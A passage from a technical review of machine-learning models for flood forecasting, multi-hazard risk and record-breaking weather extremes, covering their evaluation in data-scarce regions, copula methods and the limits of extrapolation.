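The random division was more lenient because a gauge just upstream on the same river could still be in the training data, which spatial blocks are meant to prevent. Nearing and colleagues therefore repeated the test leaving out whole river systems, climate zones and continents. When they left out climate zones, GloFAS did about as well as the LSTM on some measures. That test is the most relevant for a dry region whose climate has few gauges anywhere.

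Skill also varied widely by region. For five-year floods, the LSTM's average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South-West Pacific, while GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. In Africa, the LSTM was no better than GloFAS for one-year floods. Both models did worse in dry basins, where rivers are low for long periods and then rise suddenly.

Using only catchment maps, a random forest correctly predicted whether the LSTM would score above or below average at 73% of held-out gauges. Such predictions could warn users in places without gauges that the LSTM may perform poorly there, although the random forest was also trained on measured rivers. It was much worse at predicting whether the LSTM or GloFAS would perform better. Where GloFAS was better, it still predicted the LSTM 68% of the time.

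The study appeared in *Nature* in 2024 as *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, and Google has since replaced the model.

### What a local gauge still adds

Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, evaluated version 2 of Google's model on about 1,200 rivers from 2016 to 2023. They tested it with and without training data from the river being predicted, always on years left out of training. They scored it using the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which works like R², with the river's average flow as the baseline. GraphCast is a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind.

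| Version 2 | Forecast for | Median NSE with local flow data | Typical loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without GraphCast | The same day | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| With GraphCast | The same day | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Without GraphCast | Seven days ahead | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| With GraphCast | Seven days ahead | 0.64 | 0.10 |

On rivers with local training data, version 2's six-day forecasts were as accurate as version 1's same-day forecasts. The gain in lead time was only one day on rivers without local training data.

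The new network design and the additional training data improved predictions only for rivers with local data. Better weather forecasts improved predictions everywhere, and raised the median NSE of seven-day forecasts for rivers without local data from 0.37 to 0.48. These results don't rule out that extra gauges could help on rivers without local data, because the collections that supplied the new data include those of Denmark, Iceland, Switzerland and Spain, which may add little information about rivers in the Sahel. Cohen and colleagues also tested version 2 on one fixed set of held-out rivers but version 1 on ten rotating sets, so the comparison isn't exact.

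Results from ECMWF's LSTM, built by Taccari and colleagues, show that data gaps matter even on rivers with gauges. The team tested the model only at known gauges, and Africa still had the lowest median score and the widest spread. ECMWF's *AIFL* summary describes consistently high performance, but its maps cover only Europe, North America, South Africa, and Australia and New Zealand. On 1,218 shared rivers, the model scored 0.636 and version 1 of Google's model scored 0.678. Taccari and colleagues attribute this difference partly to Google's use of several rainfall sources, including satellites and rain gauges, whose errors can offset one another.

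Agencies that hold unpublished flow records could gain the most from training a model themselves. Google Research has released its modelling code so that forecasters can do this with their own data.

### What counts as a correct warning?

Missing gauges also make it harder to agree on how to score flood predictions. Suppose a ten-year flood on some river is any flow above 500 cubic metres per second, but the model tends to predict low, so its simulated ten-year threshold is 400. If the river's flow reaches 520 and the model predicts 420, Nearing and colleagues would count this as a hit, because each flow exceeded its own threshold. They also allowed the two crossings to be up to two days apart.

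Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored version 1 of Google's model. They applied the flood threshold from observed flows to both observed and modelled flows, and counted a predicted flood as correct only if it fell on the same day as the observed one. For ten-year floods, the share that the model missed rose from 66% to 94%, and the share of its alarms that were false rose from 68% to 93%. These figures are for estimates of the current day's flow, so forecasts would do worse. Google's model still beat GloFAS under both the original and the stricter scoring.

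An unmeasured river has no observed flood threshold, so warnings must rely on the model's own. Taccari and colleagues defend separate thresholds for this operational use. Li and colleagues reply that a model should first be shown to work on measured rivers, and that emergency services need the actual size of a flood to plan an evacuation. A relative threshold may be enough for some uses, such as triggering an early payment, but not for deciding which streets to evacuate.

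Results under the same-day rule also depend on how the data are dated. Duku (2025), in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions*, found that each of Google's predictions was dated one day later than the day it described, and shifted them all back by a day before scoring. Without that correction, accurate predictions would count as misses under the same-day rule.

### When local or physical models do better

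Li and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with models tuned to a particular region, which often outperform global ones, but they didn't run that comparison. Evidence from Africa is mixed.

Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, trained LSTMs on 53 gauges, all on the South African side of a basin that four countries share. The best version had a median NSE of only 0.109, and at 16 gauges its predictions were less accurate than using the average flow as the prediction. A version that used only rainfall was less accurate than the average flow at 41 gauges.

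Dams contributed to the poor predictions. At a gauge just below the Hartbeespoort Dam, a model trained on the whole basin had a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.006, while the same kind of model trained on that gauge alone reached 0.313. Adding satellite-based data on the water level behind the dam raised the single-gauge model's NSE to 0.416. Flow on a regulated river depends on when operators release water, and a model can't learn those decisions from data on other rivers.

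Tlhomole and colleagues didn't test a global model in their Limpopo study, so their results don't show that global models fail there. Their LSTMs used 30 days of past weather, compared with 180 in ECMWF's model and 365 in Google's, and the weaker versions used rainfall at the gauge instead of over the land upstream. They also suspect the rainfall data, because the reanalysis has few ground measurements to constrain it in a region where short, local storms bring much of the rain.

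Duku's Bakaano-Hydro model uses physics to calculate runoff from rain, soil and vegetation on a one-kilometre grid and route the water downhill, then uses a neural network to convert the result to river flow. It detected floods better than GloFAS and Google's model at 470 gauges in Africa and South America. However, Duku trained it on data from 1989 to 2016 and tested it on data from 1982 to 2016, so most of the test years were also training years. Google's model had also trained on the test gauges, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the models work on unmeasured rivers. The weather dataset ends in 2016, so a forecaster would have to replace it with live data.

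In Mali, the Red Cross releases aid when water levels upstream pass a set limit, which gives at most four days' notice. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compared this local method with the two global systems. The global systems had similar skill in areas that flood often. Both were good enough to act on more than four days ahead and covered a larger area than the local method. The team checked the forecasts against river flow and damage reports, but the poor quality of the damage reports limited the test.

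Diaz and Royz report that the International Rescue Committee used Google's flood forecasts in a system that released cash to 3,000 households in Adamawa State, Nigeria. The organisation now also has dozens of forecast points in northern Kenya, which previously had no flood forecast data. Without gauge measurements at these points, though, nobody can calculate how often the warnings are right.

Google has also extended its forecasts to flash floods in 150 countries, using AI to process news reports, according to *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (Wittenberg, 2026). News reports can provide evidence of floods that no gauge recorded, though their coverage is biased.

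### Filling gaps and choosing sites for new sensors

Machine learning can estimate missing measurements from related ones. Ferrario and colleagues report that Ghiggi and colleagues (2019) used a random forest to reconstruct monthly runoff back to 1902 from rainfall and temperature, and checked the estimates against measured river flow.

Values estimated to fill gaps in observations tend to be too smooth. In another study from the review, He and colleagues (2016) used random forests to add local detail to rainfall maps. Even after they trained separate forests for light and heavy rain, the combined model overestimated light rain and underestimated heavy rain. The monthly average might still look right, but flood predictions depend on accurate rainfall estimates for the heavy days.

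Methods that give a range instead of a single value are safer because forecasters can use the range to see where an estimate is very uncertain. For example, Tazi and colleagues (2024) estimated rainfall over high mountains with a Gaussian process, which gives such a range and combines many rough values with a few accurate ones.

The same uncertainty estimates can help researchers decide where a new instrument would be most useful. Andersson and colleagues (2023) did this for air temperature in Antarctica with a convolutional neural process, a neural network that, like a Gaussian process, gives an uncertainty for every location. They used it to find the site where an additional sensor would most reduce prediction uncertainty. A site beside an existing station scores poorly because its readings would be nearly the same as the station's.

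Using a model to choose sensor locations works only as well as the model represents similarities between places. If it treats temperature as varying smoothly across a mountain range, it will recommend too few sensors there. A method that minimises average uncertainty over a map gives an empty desert the same weight as a city, so a warning service would have to add weights for the people at risk. These methods can't replace an instrument where rainfall or flow varies in ways that nearby measurements don't reveal.

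### Treating estimates as observations

Values estimated to fill gaps in a dataset can look the same as measurements. When a model is trained and tested on these values, its test score improves when it reproduces the errors of the gap-filling method.

*Global hydrological reanalyses* recommends simulated river flows, including those from GloFAS, to make up for missing gauges. These simulations give planners some idea of a river's past where no record exists, but they are a poor reference for testing another model. *Hapi* (2026), a transformer that forecasts river flow across whole continents, used the GloFAS reanalysis as the reference for its map-wide tests, so a high score on them means that the model reproduces GloFAS well. The researchers also checked the model independently against 3,869 gauges in the United States, where it beat GloFAS at about two-thirds of the sites. That is good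 evidence for American rivers, but it can't show how the model performs in countries with few gauges.

Estimates can also replace missing inputs. Version 2 of Google's model trains on river records back to 1980, but its weather forecast archives begin only around 2012 and 2016. Cohen and colleagues filled the earlier years with ERA5-Land estimates, assuming that their statistics are close enough to those of the forecasts. Taccari and colleagues' rainfall comparison suggests that this assumption is weakest in Africa and South America. The test years began in 2016, so the published scores already reflect much of any harm from the substitution, but only for rivers with gauges.

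Taccari and colleagues addressed the mismatch by training their model first on ERA5-Land and then on actual forecasts from 2016 to 2019. The second stage raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.44, mainly by improving predictions for rivers where the model had been badly wrong, but scores fell by more than 0.1 on 22.7% of rivers. This stage also required flow records from those four years, which only 2,010 rivers had.

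Nearing and colleagues flagged some of their filled-in inputs, which lets a model treat them differently from measurements. If a dataset keeps such flags, later users can also remove the estimates before testing. Even in a region with few real measurements, some have to be reserved for testing and kept out of both gap-filling and training, although this leaves the model with less to learn from.

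## Can the models represent hazards that interact?

Most models can't yet represent interacting hazards because most studies model each hazard separately. A team that models floods and landslides separately learns nothing about how one affects the other, even with good records of both. Two hazards may occur together more often than they would by chance, one may trigger the other, or one may leave people and buildings more vulnerable to the next. Researchers have made the most progress on hazards that occur together and the least on changes in vulnerability.

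### Separate maps laid over one another

Most multi-hazard susceptibility maps, like the Iranian one by Yousefi and colleagues, combine separate maps of single hazards. Sreevalsan-Nair and Mundayatt find that teams average the maps, weight them, count the hazards above a threshold, or give each combination of hazard levels its own colour. Data scientists call this late fusion, because the models exchange no information before making their predictions.

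For example, Zhang, Wang and Lu (2023), in *Machine learning-enabled regional multi-hazards risk assessment considering social vulnerability*, rated floods, wildfires and earthquakes in Idaho as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and averaged the three ratings. A city rated 3, 2 and 1 therefore gets the same score as a city rated 2 for all three hazards. The score also doesn't account for interactions between the hazards.

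In August 2026, Mundayatt and colleagues still trained separate random forests for floods and landslides, then combined the results in a risk map with nine classes.

An overlay is good enough for finding land free of every hazard, but it is much less useful after a first hazard has struck. Suppose a village normally has a 1% yearly chance of a debris flow, but a 30% chance in the year after a fire, and that fires occur in 2% of years. The long-run average is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6% a year. A map that showed this average correctly would still understate the danger nearly twentyfold in the year after a fire.

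Some teams describe interactions between hazards without estimating how strong they are. For example, Ferrario and colleagues cite Rusk and colleagues (2022), who drew up a matrix of links between floods, landslides and wildfires in the Hindu Kush and Himalaya. The matrix covers direct links, links through the environment (a fire strips a slope of plants) and links through infrastructure (a landslide breaks a dam).

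### How few studies cover interactions

Tiggeloven and colleagues reviewed 324 papers on early warning. Only four concern several hazards, and only one of those models an interaction between them. The search was limited to early warning, so it would have missed much of the research on compound events, but the reviewers describe the same gap in working systems, most of which monitor a single hazard.

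Ferrario and colleagues find that methods suited to interactions, such as graph neural networks, remain marginal in every topic they reviewed. A graph neural network represents places or objects as points joined by links, so conditions at one point can affect the prediction for another. Researchers already use these networks for weather and river floods, but mostly for one hazard at a time. The review left out Bayesian networks, a common way to model chains of events, because other reviews cover them, so it understates the total work on interactions.

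Multi-hazard disasters are common, but estimates of their share depend on the definition. *Reclassifying historical disasters* used the "associated hazard" entries in EM-DAT and classed about 19% of 16,535 disasters since 1900 as multi-hazard. In *What can we learn about multi-hazard impacts from global disaster records?*, Jäger, de Ruiter and colleagues (2025) put the share at 35% of events from 2000 to 2018. They also linked separate records from the same country if the affected areas overlapped by at least half and the hazards came no more than three months apart.

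Multi-hazard events accounted for 78% of the damage and 69% of the deaths in that study, but they also contained 61% of all the individual hazards, so these shares are less disproportionate than they first appear. Overlap also doesn't prove that the hazards interacted. Most of the locations are whole provinces or states, so two storms could count as one event even if they hit different towns.

### When two hazards strike together

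To estimate how often two hazards coincide, a model needs records of both from the same place and period, such as daily river flow and sea level at a river mouth. The records must be long enough to include several occasions when both were high.

If two hazards are independent and each has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of both occurring in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This usually underestimates the risk of river and coastal flooding occurring together, because one storm can bring heavy rain and push the sea ashore.

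A copula describes the link between two variables separately from the behaviour of each. The analyst first fits a probability distribution to each variable, then uses it to convert every value to a number between 0 and 1. A river level that only 1% of years exceed becomes 0.99. The copula, written C(u, v), is the probability that the first number is at most u and the second at most v. One common choice is the Gumbel copula:

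C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

The parameter θ sets the strength of the link. A value of 1 means independence, and higher values mean a stronger link, especially between extremes. For two hazards that each have a 1% chance, u and v are both 0.99. With θ = 2, the calculation is:

1. −ln 0.99 = 0.01005
2. C(0.99, 0.99) = exp(−√2 × 0.01005) = 0.98589
3. Chance that both exceed their 1% level = 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 0.98589 = 0.00589

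The two hazards therefore coincide in about one year in 170, almost 60 times as often as if they were independent.

The choice of copula matters as much as the strength of the link. The four linked copulas in the table below have the same overall rank correlation: of two years picked at random, the one with the higher river level also has the higher sea level 75% of the time. They differ in how likely extreme river and sea levels are to occur in the same year.

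| Copula | Expected years in a 40-year record when both exceed their 10% level | How often both exceed their 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.4 | One year in 10,000 |
| Clayton | 1.0 | One year in 3,400 |
| Frank | 1.5 | One year in 1,800 |
| Gaussian | 1.9 | One year in 370 |
| Gumbel | 2.5 | One year in 170 |

A 40-year record with two years in which both hazards passed their 10% level would not be unusual under any of the four linked copulas. Yet the copulas' estimates of how often both hazards pass their 1% level differ by a factor of 20. The record is unlikely to show directly which estimate is right, because even under the Gumbel copula there is a 79% chance that no year in 40 has both hazards above their 1% level. Statistical tests of fit use all the data, but most of it comes from ordinary years. Physical knowledge can help, for instance if the worst river floods and the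 highest seas are known to come from the same storms.

The problem grows with the number of variables. A vine copula builds a joint distribution from pair copulas, and it needs six of them for four variables and 45 for ten. Ferrario and colleagues add that copulas represent physical causes only indirectly and are poorly suited to forecasting. They suggest combining the two approaches, which few studies have done. For example, an LSTM could forecast the river's flow, and a copula could estimate the chance that a high flow coincides with a high sea.

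### A neural network for floods and landslides together

A single machine-learning model can also estimate two hazards. In *FL-MHSM*, Mundayatt and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026) trained a neural network to predict flood and landslide susceptibility together in Nepal and the Indian state of Kerala. For each place, the network gives an estimate for each hazard, the uncertainty of both, and a correlation between them. They compared it with separate boosted-tree models and with a mixture in which a small third network weights the two sets of predictions. The table gives the AUC of each.

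| Hazard and region | Separate models | Joint network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, Kerala | 0.898 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Landslides, Kerala | 0.926 | 0.880 | 0.924 |
| Floods, Nepal | 0.918 | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| Landslides, Nepal | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.914 |

The joint network ranked places less well than the separate models in three of the four cases, but it also found a larger share of the affected places in three. The mixture clearly beat the separate models only for landslides in Nepal. These results don't show how much modelling the hazards together helps, because the joint model was a neural network and the separate ones were boosted trees. A fairer test would compare the joint network with two separate networks of the same design.

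The average correlation between floods and landslides was weak and negative, −0.12 in Kerala and −0.09 in Nepal. This is plausible because water collects on low, flat ground and landslides need slopes. The labels record whether each hazard has occurred at a place, but don't match the dates. The correlation also misses the connection when a landslide dams a river and floods a village downstream, because the two hazards occur in different places. The network therefore models whether the same land is prone to both hazards, not whether they occur together.

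The validation was also weak, so the scores of all three models are probably too high. Mundayatt and Sreevalsan-Nair first added synthetic hazard points, drawn mostly from areas where recorded events cluster. They then split the points in each ecological zone into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, without holding out whole areas. A test point could therefore be as little as 100 metres from a training point, and some of the hazard points in the test set may be places where nobody recorded a hazard.

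### Compound events in which nothing is extreme

Researchers usually look for compound events by setting a threshold for each variable, such as the hottest 5% of days, and then checking where and when the extremes overlap. Ferrario and colleagues describe a study by Sutanto and colleagues (2020) that used this method to find heatwaves, droughts and fire weather that occurred together or in sequence. The reviewers warn that the method can miss events in which no variable is extreme on its own.

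Suppose a town at a river mouth floods when the river and the sea together raise the water by more than 3 metres. An analyst counts either contribution as extreme only if it exceeds 2 metres. On a day when each adds 1.6 metres, the water rises by 3.2 metres and the town floods, but the analyst does not list the flood as a compound event because neither contribution counts as extreme.

Lowering the thresholds only partly solves this. If the analyst requires both variables to exceed 1.5 metres, the list will include that day but omit a day with 2.5 metres from the river and 0.8 metres from the sea, which also floods the town. On a graph of river against sea, the harmful days lie above a diagonal line, but a pair of fixed thresholds can only mark off a rectangle. The copula calculation above has the same limitation, because it counts only years in which both hazards exceed their 1% level.

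One solution is to set the threshold on the combined quantity, here the total water level. A copula can still help, because it gives probabilities for all combinations of river and sea conditions, and the analyst can add up the probability of those that exceed the threshold. Another solution is to model the harm directly. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used copulas to link spring rainfall and maximum temperature to crop yields, and compared the losses from heat or drought alone with the losses from both. Pilkington and Mahmoud (2017) trained a neural network to predict the economic damage from US hurricanes using wind, pressure, storm surge, rainfall and the place of landfall. Such a model can learn which combinations are harmful without any thresholds, but only if its damage records contain enough examples of those combinations.

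### When one hazard triggers another

Besides the order of events, a model of triggering needs data on where each hazard occurred and the delay between them. The data must also include cases in which the first hazard occurred and the second did not follow. Without these cases, the model can't estimate how often a fire leads to a debris flow, because its data include only the fires that did.

*Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance* (2026) points out that hazards can be statistically dependent without one triggering the other. For example, the same storm can bring both wind and rain, but the wind does not cause the rain. The paper proposes a graph whose arrows show which hazards could physically trigger others, and uses a statistical model to estimate the strength of each link under different climate conditions. An insurer can then add up the losses from a whole chain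 over a year. The paper tests this design on controlled numerical examples, which can show that the calculation works but not that the links match real disasters.

Jiang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating propagation probability from meteorological to ecological droughts*, combined machine learning with copulas on real data. They studied how a shortage of rain (meteorological drought) turns into a shortage of water for plants (ecological drought) in north-western China, using a rainfall index and an index of the water that vegetation needs and gets. They identified 130 meteorological and 184 ecological droughts that occurred between 1982 and 2020. They then linked droughts that overlapped enough in time and area, which produced 46 groups, more than half of them containing several droughts of both types.

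A classifier first uses the length, severity and area of a rainfall drought to estimate the probability that it will cause any ecological drought. A vine copula, fitted to the 46 linked groups, then gives the probability that the ecological drought will reach a certain severity. The final estimate is the product of these two probabilities.

The classifier is needed because the copula was fitted only to droughts that spread to vegetation. For one six-month rainfall drought that caused no ecological drought, the copula alone gave a 63.3% probability of at least moderate ecological drought. Adding the classifier lowered the estimate to 24.8%.

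Jiang and colleagues tested eleven classifiers with five-fold cross-validation on 81 rainfall droughts, some of them merged from several smaller ones. The best, quadratic discriminant analysis, separates two classes with a curved boundary and was right 93% of the time. If the 46 linked groups are among those 81 droughts, always predicting an ecological drought would have been right 57% of the time. The classifier clearly learned something, but its score is probably a little high because the team used the same cross-validation to choose it and describes no separate test set.

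The evidence for the copula is weaker. The researchers checked only how well it fitted the 46 groups, not how well it predicted new droughts. A Gaussian copula passed their tests for three of the six pairs of variables, a Frank copula for two and a Gumbel copula for one. With so few groups, passing shows little more than that any misfit was too small to detect. These copulas can give very different probabilities for extremes, so the team's estimate of a 14.7% chance of an extreme ecological drought after a very long, widespread and severe rainfall drought is much less certain than its 80% estimate for a moderate one.

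The labels also depend on the rule for linking droughts. When the team required a 90% overlap in area, it found only 23 linked groups. It chose a 15% overlap because this gave the most groups for fitting the models. Droughts can also overlap without one causing the other, for instance if heat or irrigation upstream dries out the vegetation.

More recent work on triggering includes earthquake models, which are outside climate risk but show what such a model can look like. *Spatially-Heterogeneous Causal Bayesian Networks for Seismic Multi-Hazard Estimation* (2025) links ground conditions to landslides, liquefaction (shaken soil that behaves like a liquid) and building damage. Nobody observes these outcomes directly across the whole area, so the model infers them from maps of apparent damage. The strength of each causal link can vary from place to place. *Multi-resolution Score-Based Variational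 Graphical Diffusion for Causal Disaster System Modeling and Inference* (2025) also estimates several earthquake-triggered hazards jointly, and outperformed other methods on the Puerto Rico, Haiti and Turkey-Syria earthquakes. It treats the damage as almost instantaneous. A model of debris flows after a fire would also have to predict the delay, because the slope may fail only when heavy rain arrives months later.

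Some researchers try to infer causal links from data instead of specifying them. Tárraga and colleagues (2024), whose work Ferrario and colleagues review, looked for the causes of displacement during droughts in Somalia between 2016 and 2023. Their method could separate the delayed effects of drought, food and water problems, and conflict. But it assumes that the data include every important cause and that the causal links stay the same over time, and both assumptions are hard to defend in a country at war.

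### When one hazard changes vulnerability to the next

One hazard can make a second one more harmful without making the second one stronger. Suppose a debris flow would destroy 20% of the value of a sound house but 50% of the value of a house whose walls a fire has weakened. A model that uses the sound house's damage curve for both will underestimate the loss. If the fire has already burned the house down, the model will overestimate the loss because it counts the same house twice.

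Protective measures can interact too. A house on stilts is safer in a flood but may be more likely to collapse in an earthquake. Ferrario and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed neither model nor discuss interactions between vulnerabilities. Most use building footprints, land-use classes or census figures that stay fixed after a disaster.

Jäger and colleagues looked for such effects in EM-DAT by comparing the harm from pairs of hazards with the harm from single hazards. They distinguish four patterns. A pair can do more harm than the two hazards would separately, or about the same amount. One hazard can account for nearly all the harm, or the harm can reach a ceiling because little is left to lose. Pairs did at least as much harm as single hazards in every pattern, but not always as much as two single hazards added together. A model that multiplies the losses from every pair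 by a fixed factor would therefore be wrong for many pairs.

These comparisons can't show why a pair did more harm. The second hazard may have been stronger, more people may have been in its path, or the first may have left them more vulnerable. An earlier study by Budimir and colleagues (2014) had a similar problem. It found more deaths when an earthquake came with landslides, but lacked the data to test whether the combined death toll exceeded the sum of the deaths each hazard would have caused separately.

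Databases that record hazards separately obscure many of these cases. EM-DAT has separate records for Cyclones Idai and Kenneth, which both struck Mozambique in 2019, so a model trained on individual records would not capture that Kenneth hit a country still recovering from Idai. When one record covers several hazards, it usually gives only the total harm, so analysts have to estimate how much each hazard caused.

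Disaster Risk Gateway's *Multi-hazards events database* is meant to fill part of this gap. More than 100 contributors have compiled about 160 events, with details of how the hazards interacted and how well protective measures worked. These records are useful for comparing cases, but there are too few to train a general model. Jäger and colleagues use nine hazard types, which can form 36 different pairs, so 160 events would average fewer than five per pair.

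To learn how vulnerability changes, a model would need data on the condition of the same buildings and households before the first hazard, between the two, and after the second. Satellites can supply some of this data, such as which roofs are missing when the next storm arrives. Someone would have to collect the rest by inspecting buildings and interviewing families after the first disaster, before anyone knows whether a second will follow.

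## Can models trained on the past predict events more extreme than any in the record?

Models have few examples of rare hazard combinations to learn from, and none of events stronger than any on record. Predicting these unprecedented events requires extrapolation, which means making predictions for conditions outside the range of the training data. Some models can't extrapolate because of how they calculate their output. Others can in principle, but recent studies disagree about how well.

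### Why a random forest stops at its highest label

A decision tree sorts its training examples into groups and predicts the average label of the group that a new case falls into. That average can't be higher than the largest label in the group. A random forest averages the predictions of its trees, so it can't predict a value above the largest label in its training data.

Suppose a city's losses from heat rise by 2 units for every degree above 30 °C, and the hottest day in the training data reached 38 °C. The largest loss in that data is then 2 × 8 = 16 units.

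| Temperature | True loss | Closest a random forest can get | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 38 °C | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 42 °C | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 45 °C | 30 | 16 | 14 |

A real random forest would do worse than this. If a tree's hottest leaf contains days of 36, 37 and 38 °C, the tree predicts their average loss, 14, for all three days and for a day of 42 °C. Each tree also trains on a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the examples, so more than a third of the trees train without the hottest day.

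Boosted trees add up many small corrections, and the total can exceed the largest training label when several predictors are extreme together. But if temperature is the only predictor, they predict the same value at 42 °C as at 38 °C, because their decision rules don't distinguish between temperatures above the highest one in training. This limit matters most for predictions of harm, for which Ferrario and colleagues found that researchers mostly use tree-based models. An ordinary test set won't reveal the limit unless it includes days hotter than any in training.

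The estimate from a standard Gaussian process drifts back towards the average for all days as the temperature moves away from the data, but its uncertainty range widens, which warns the user. A linear regression would correctly predict a loss of 24 at 42 °C, but only because the true relationship in this example is a straight line. If hospitals filled up at 40 °C and each further degree did more harm, the regression would also predict too little.

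### How neural networks level off

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), always gives a value between −1 and 1. Increasing the sum from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.76 to 0.96, but increasing it from 3 to 4 raises the output only from 0.995 to 0.999. At that point the unit is saturated, so a heavier storm hardly changes its output.

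The LSTMs that researchers use for river flow have this limit built in. Each of their outputs, h, is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by the tanh of an internal state, so it also lies between −1 and 1. In the usual design, the last layer calculates the flow as a weighted sum of these outputs:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The predicted flow can therefore never exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, and training fixes all of these numbers. If b is 1 mm of runoff a day and there are 100 weights of 0.5 mm each, the network can't predict more than 51 mm a day, even if 300 mm of rain falls. In practice, its predictions level off well below that, because reaching 51 mm would require all 100 outputs to be at their limits at the same time.

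Many newer networks use activation functions with no upper limit, such as the rectified linear unit, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far outside the training data, the predictions of a simple network of these units follow a straight line. They can exceed every label in the training data, but training does not test whether the slope of that line is right.

The training objective can also make a model underestimate extremes. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a weather pattern leads to 36 °C nine times in ten and to 42 °C once. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 36.6 °C, which is 5.4 °C too low on the day the temperature reaches 42 °C. A model can therefore miss a record even if its design allows it to predict one.

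### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of weather models on unprecedented conditions in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5, ECMWF's global reanalysis, to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. These records covered 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the models tested. A value in 2018 or 2020 counted as record-breaking if it went beyond the record for that cell and month.

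For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single large heatwave can produce thousands. A heat record for January may be cooler than an ordinary day in July, so some records fall outside the range of a model's training data for that time of year but well within the range for that location.

The team compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, with three AI models from 2022 or 2023: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had a lower root mean square error (a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead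 and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They were too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold days. HRES underestimated large heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if softly capped near the most extreme value in their training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

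*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and found only a handful that deal explicitly with record-breaking events. These generally favour physical models, though results vary by case. In December 2022, a cold front over the US High Plains lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than physical models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sharp temperature drop.

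### Is the shortfall a failure to extrapolate?

All the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested are deterministic, meaning they give one value instead of a range, so they are subject to the averaging described above. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue that an error that grows with the margin doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate, because choosing the test days by their outcome can also cause it.

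Even an ideal forecast will underestimate the hottest days on average, because chance also tends to push the temperature up on those days. Suppose the forecast accounts for 90% of the variance in temperature around the seasonal normal, the rest is chance, and both parts follow a normal distribution. Days that turn out 10 °C above normal will then have had an average forecast of 9 °C above normal, and days 15 °C above normal an average forecast of 13.5 °C. The average shortfall grows from 1 to 1.5 °C, in proportion to how far the temperature is above normal.

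This can't be the whole explanation. A single physical run of the same quality would fall short by the same amount on average, since its random errors are as likely to lower the forecast as to raise it, but HRES fell short by much less.

The choice of reference data probably explains some of the remaining difference. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5, but checked HRES against its own starting states, which are ECMWF's estimates of the actual weather at the start of each forecast. On the heat and cold records selected from ERA5, those starting states were slightly less extreme, so HRES had an easier target. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. All three AI models predicted heat and cold records better than HRES when ERA5 was the reference for every model, but HRES did best when its own starting states were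 the reference. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so that part of the original finding is more robust.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test that compared every model with the same reference, HRES's starting states. HRES was still more accurate than the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. But the operational GraphCast had received extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, 2020. Its errors on that year's record-breaking weather can't be due to a lack of such weather in its training data, so some other cause, such as averaging, must contribute.

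*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them, which can undo much of the damping. After this recalibration, the AI forecasts in most cases had more potential than the physics-based ones to predict record highs and lows. The recalibration used outcomes from the test period, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, and a forecaster could not have achieved them at the time.

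### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts covering the range of possible outcomes. Some members can predict a likely 36 °C and others an unlikely 42 °C, so the model doesn't have to average the two. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this and found that the models mostly beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat.

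In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on forecasts for 2022 up to five days ahead. They also included the physical ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

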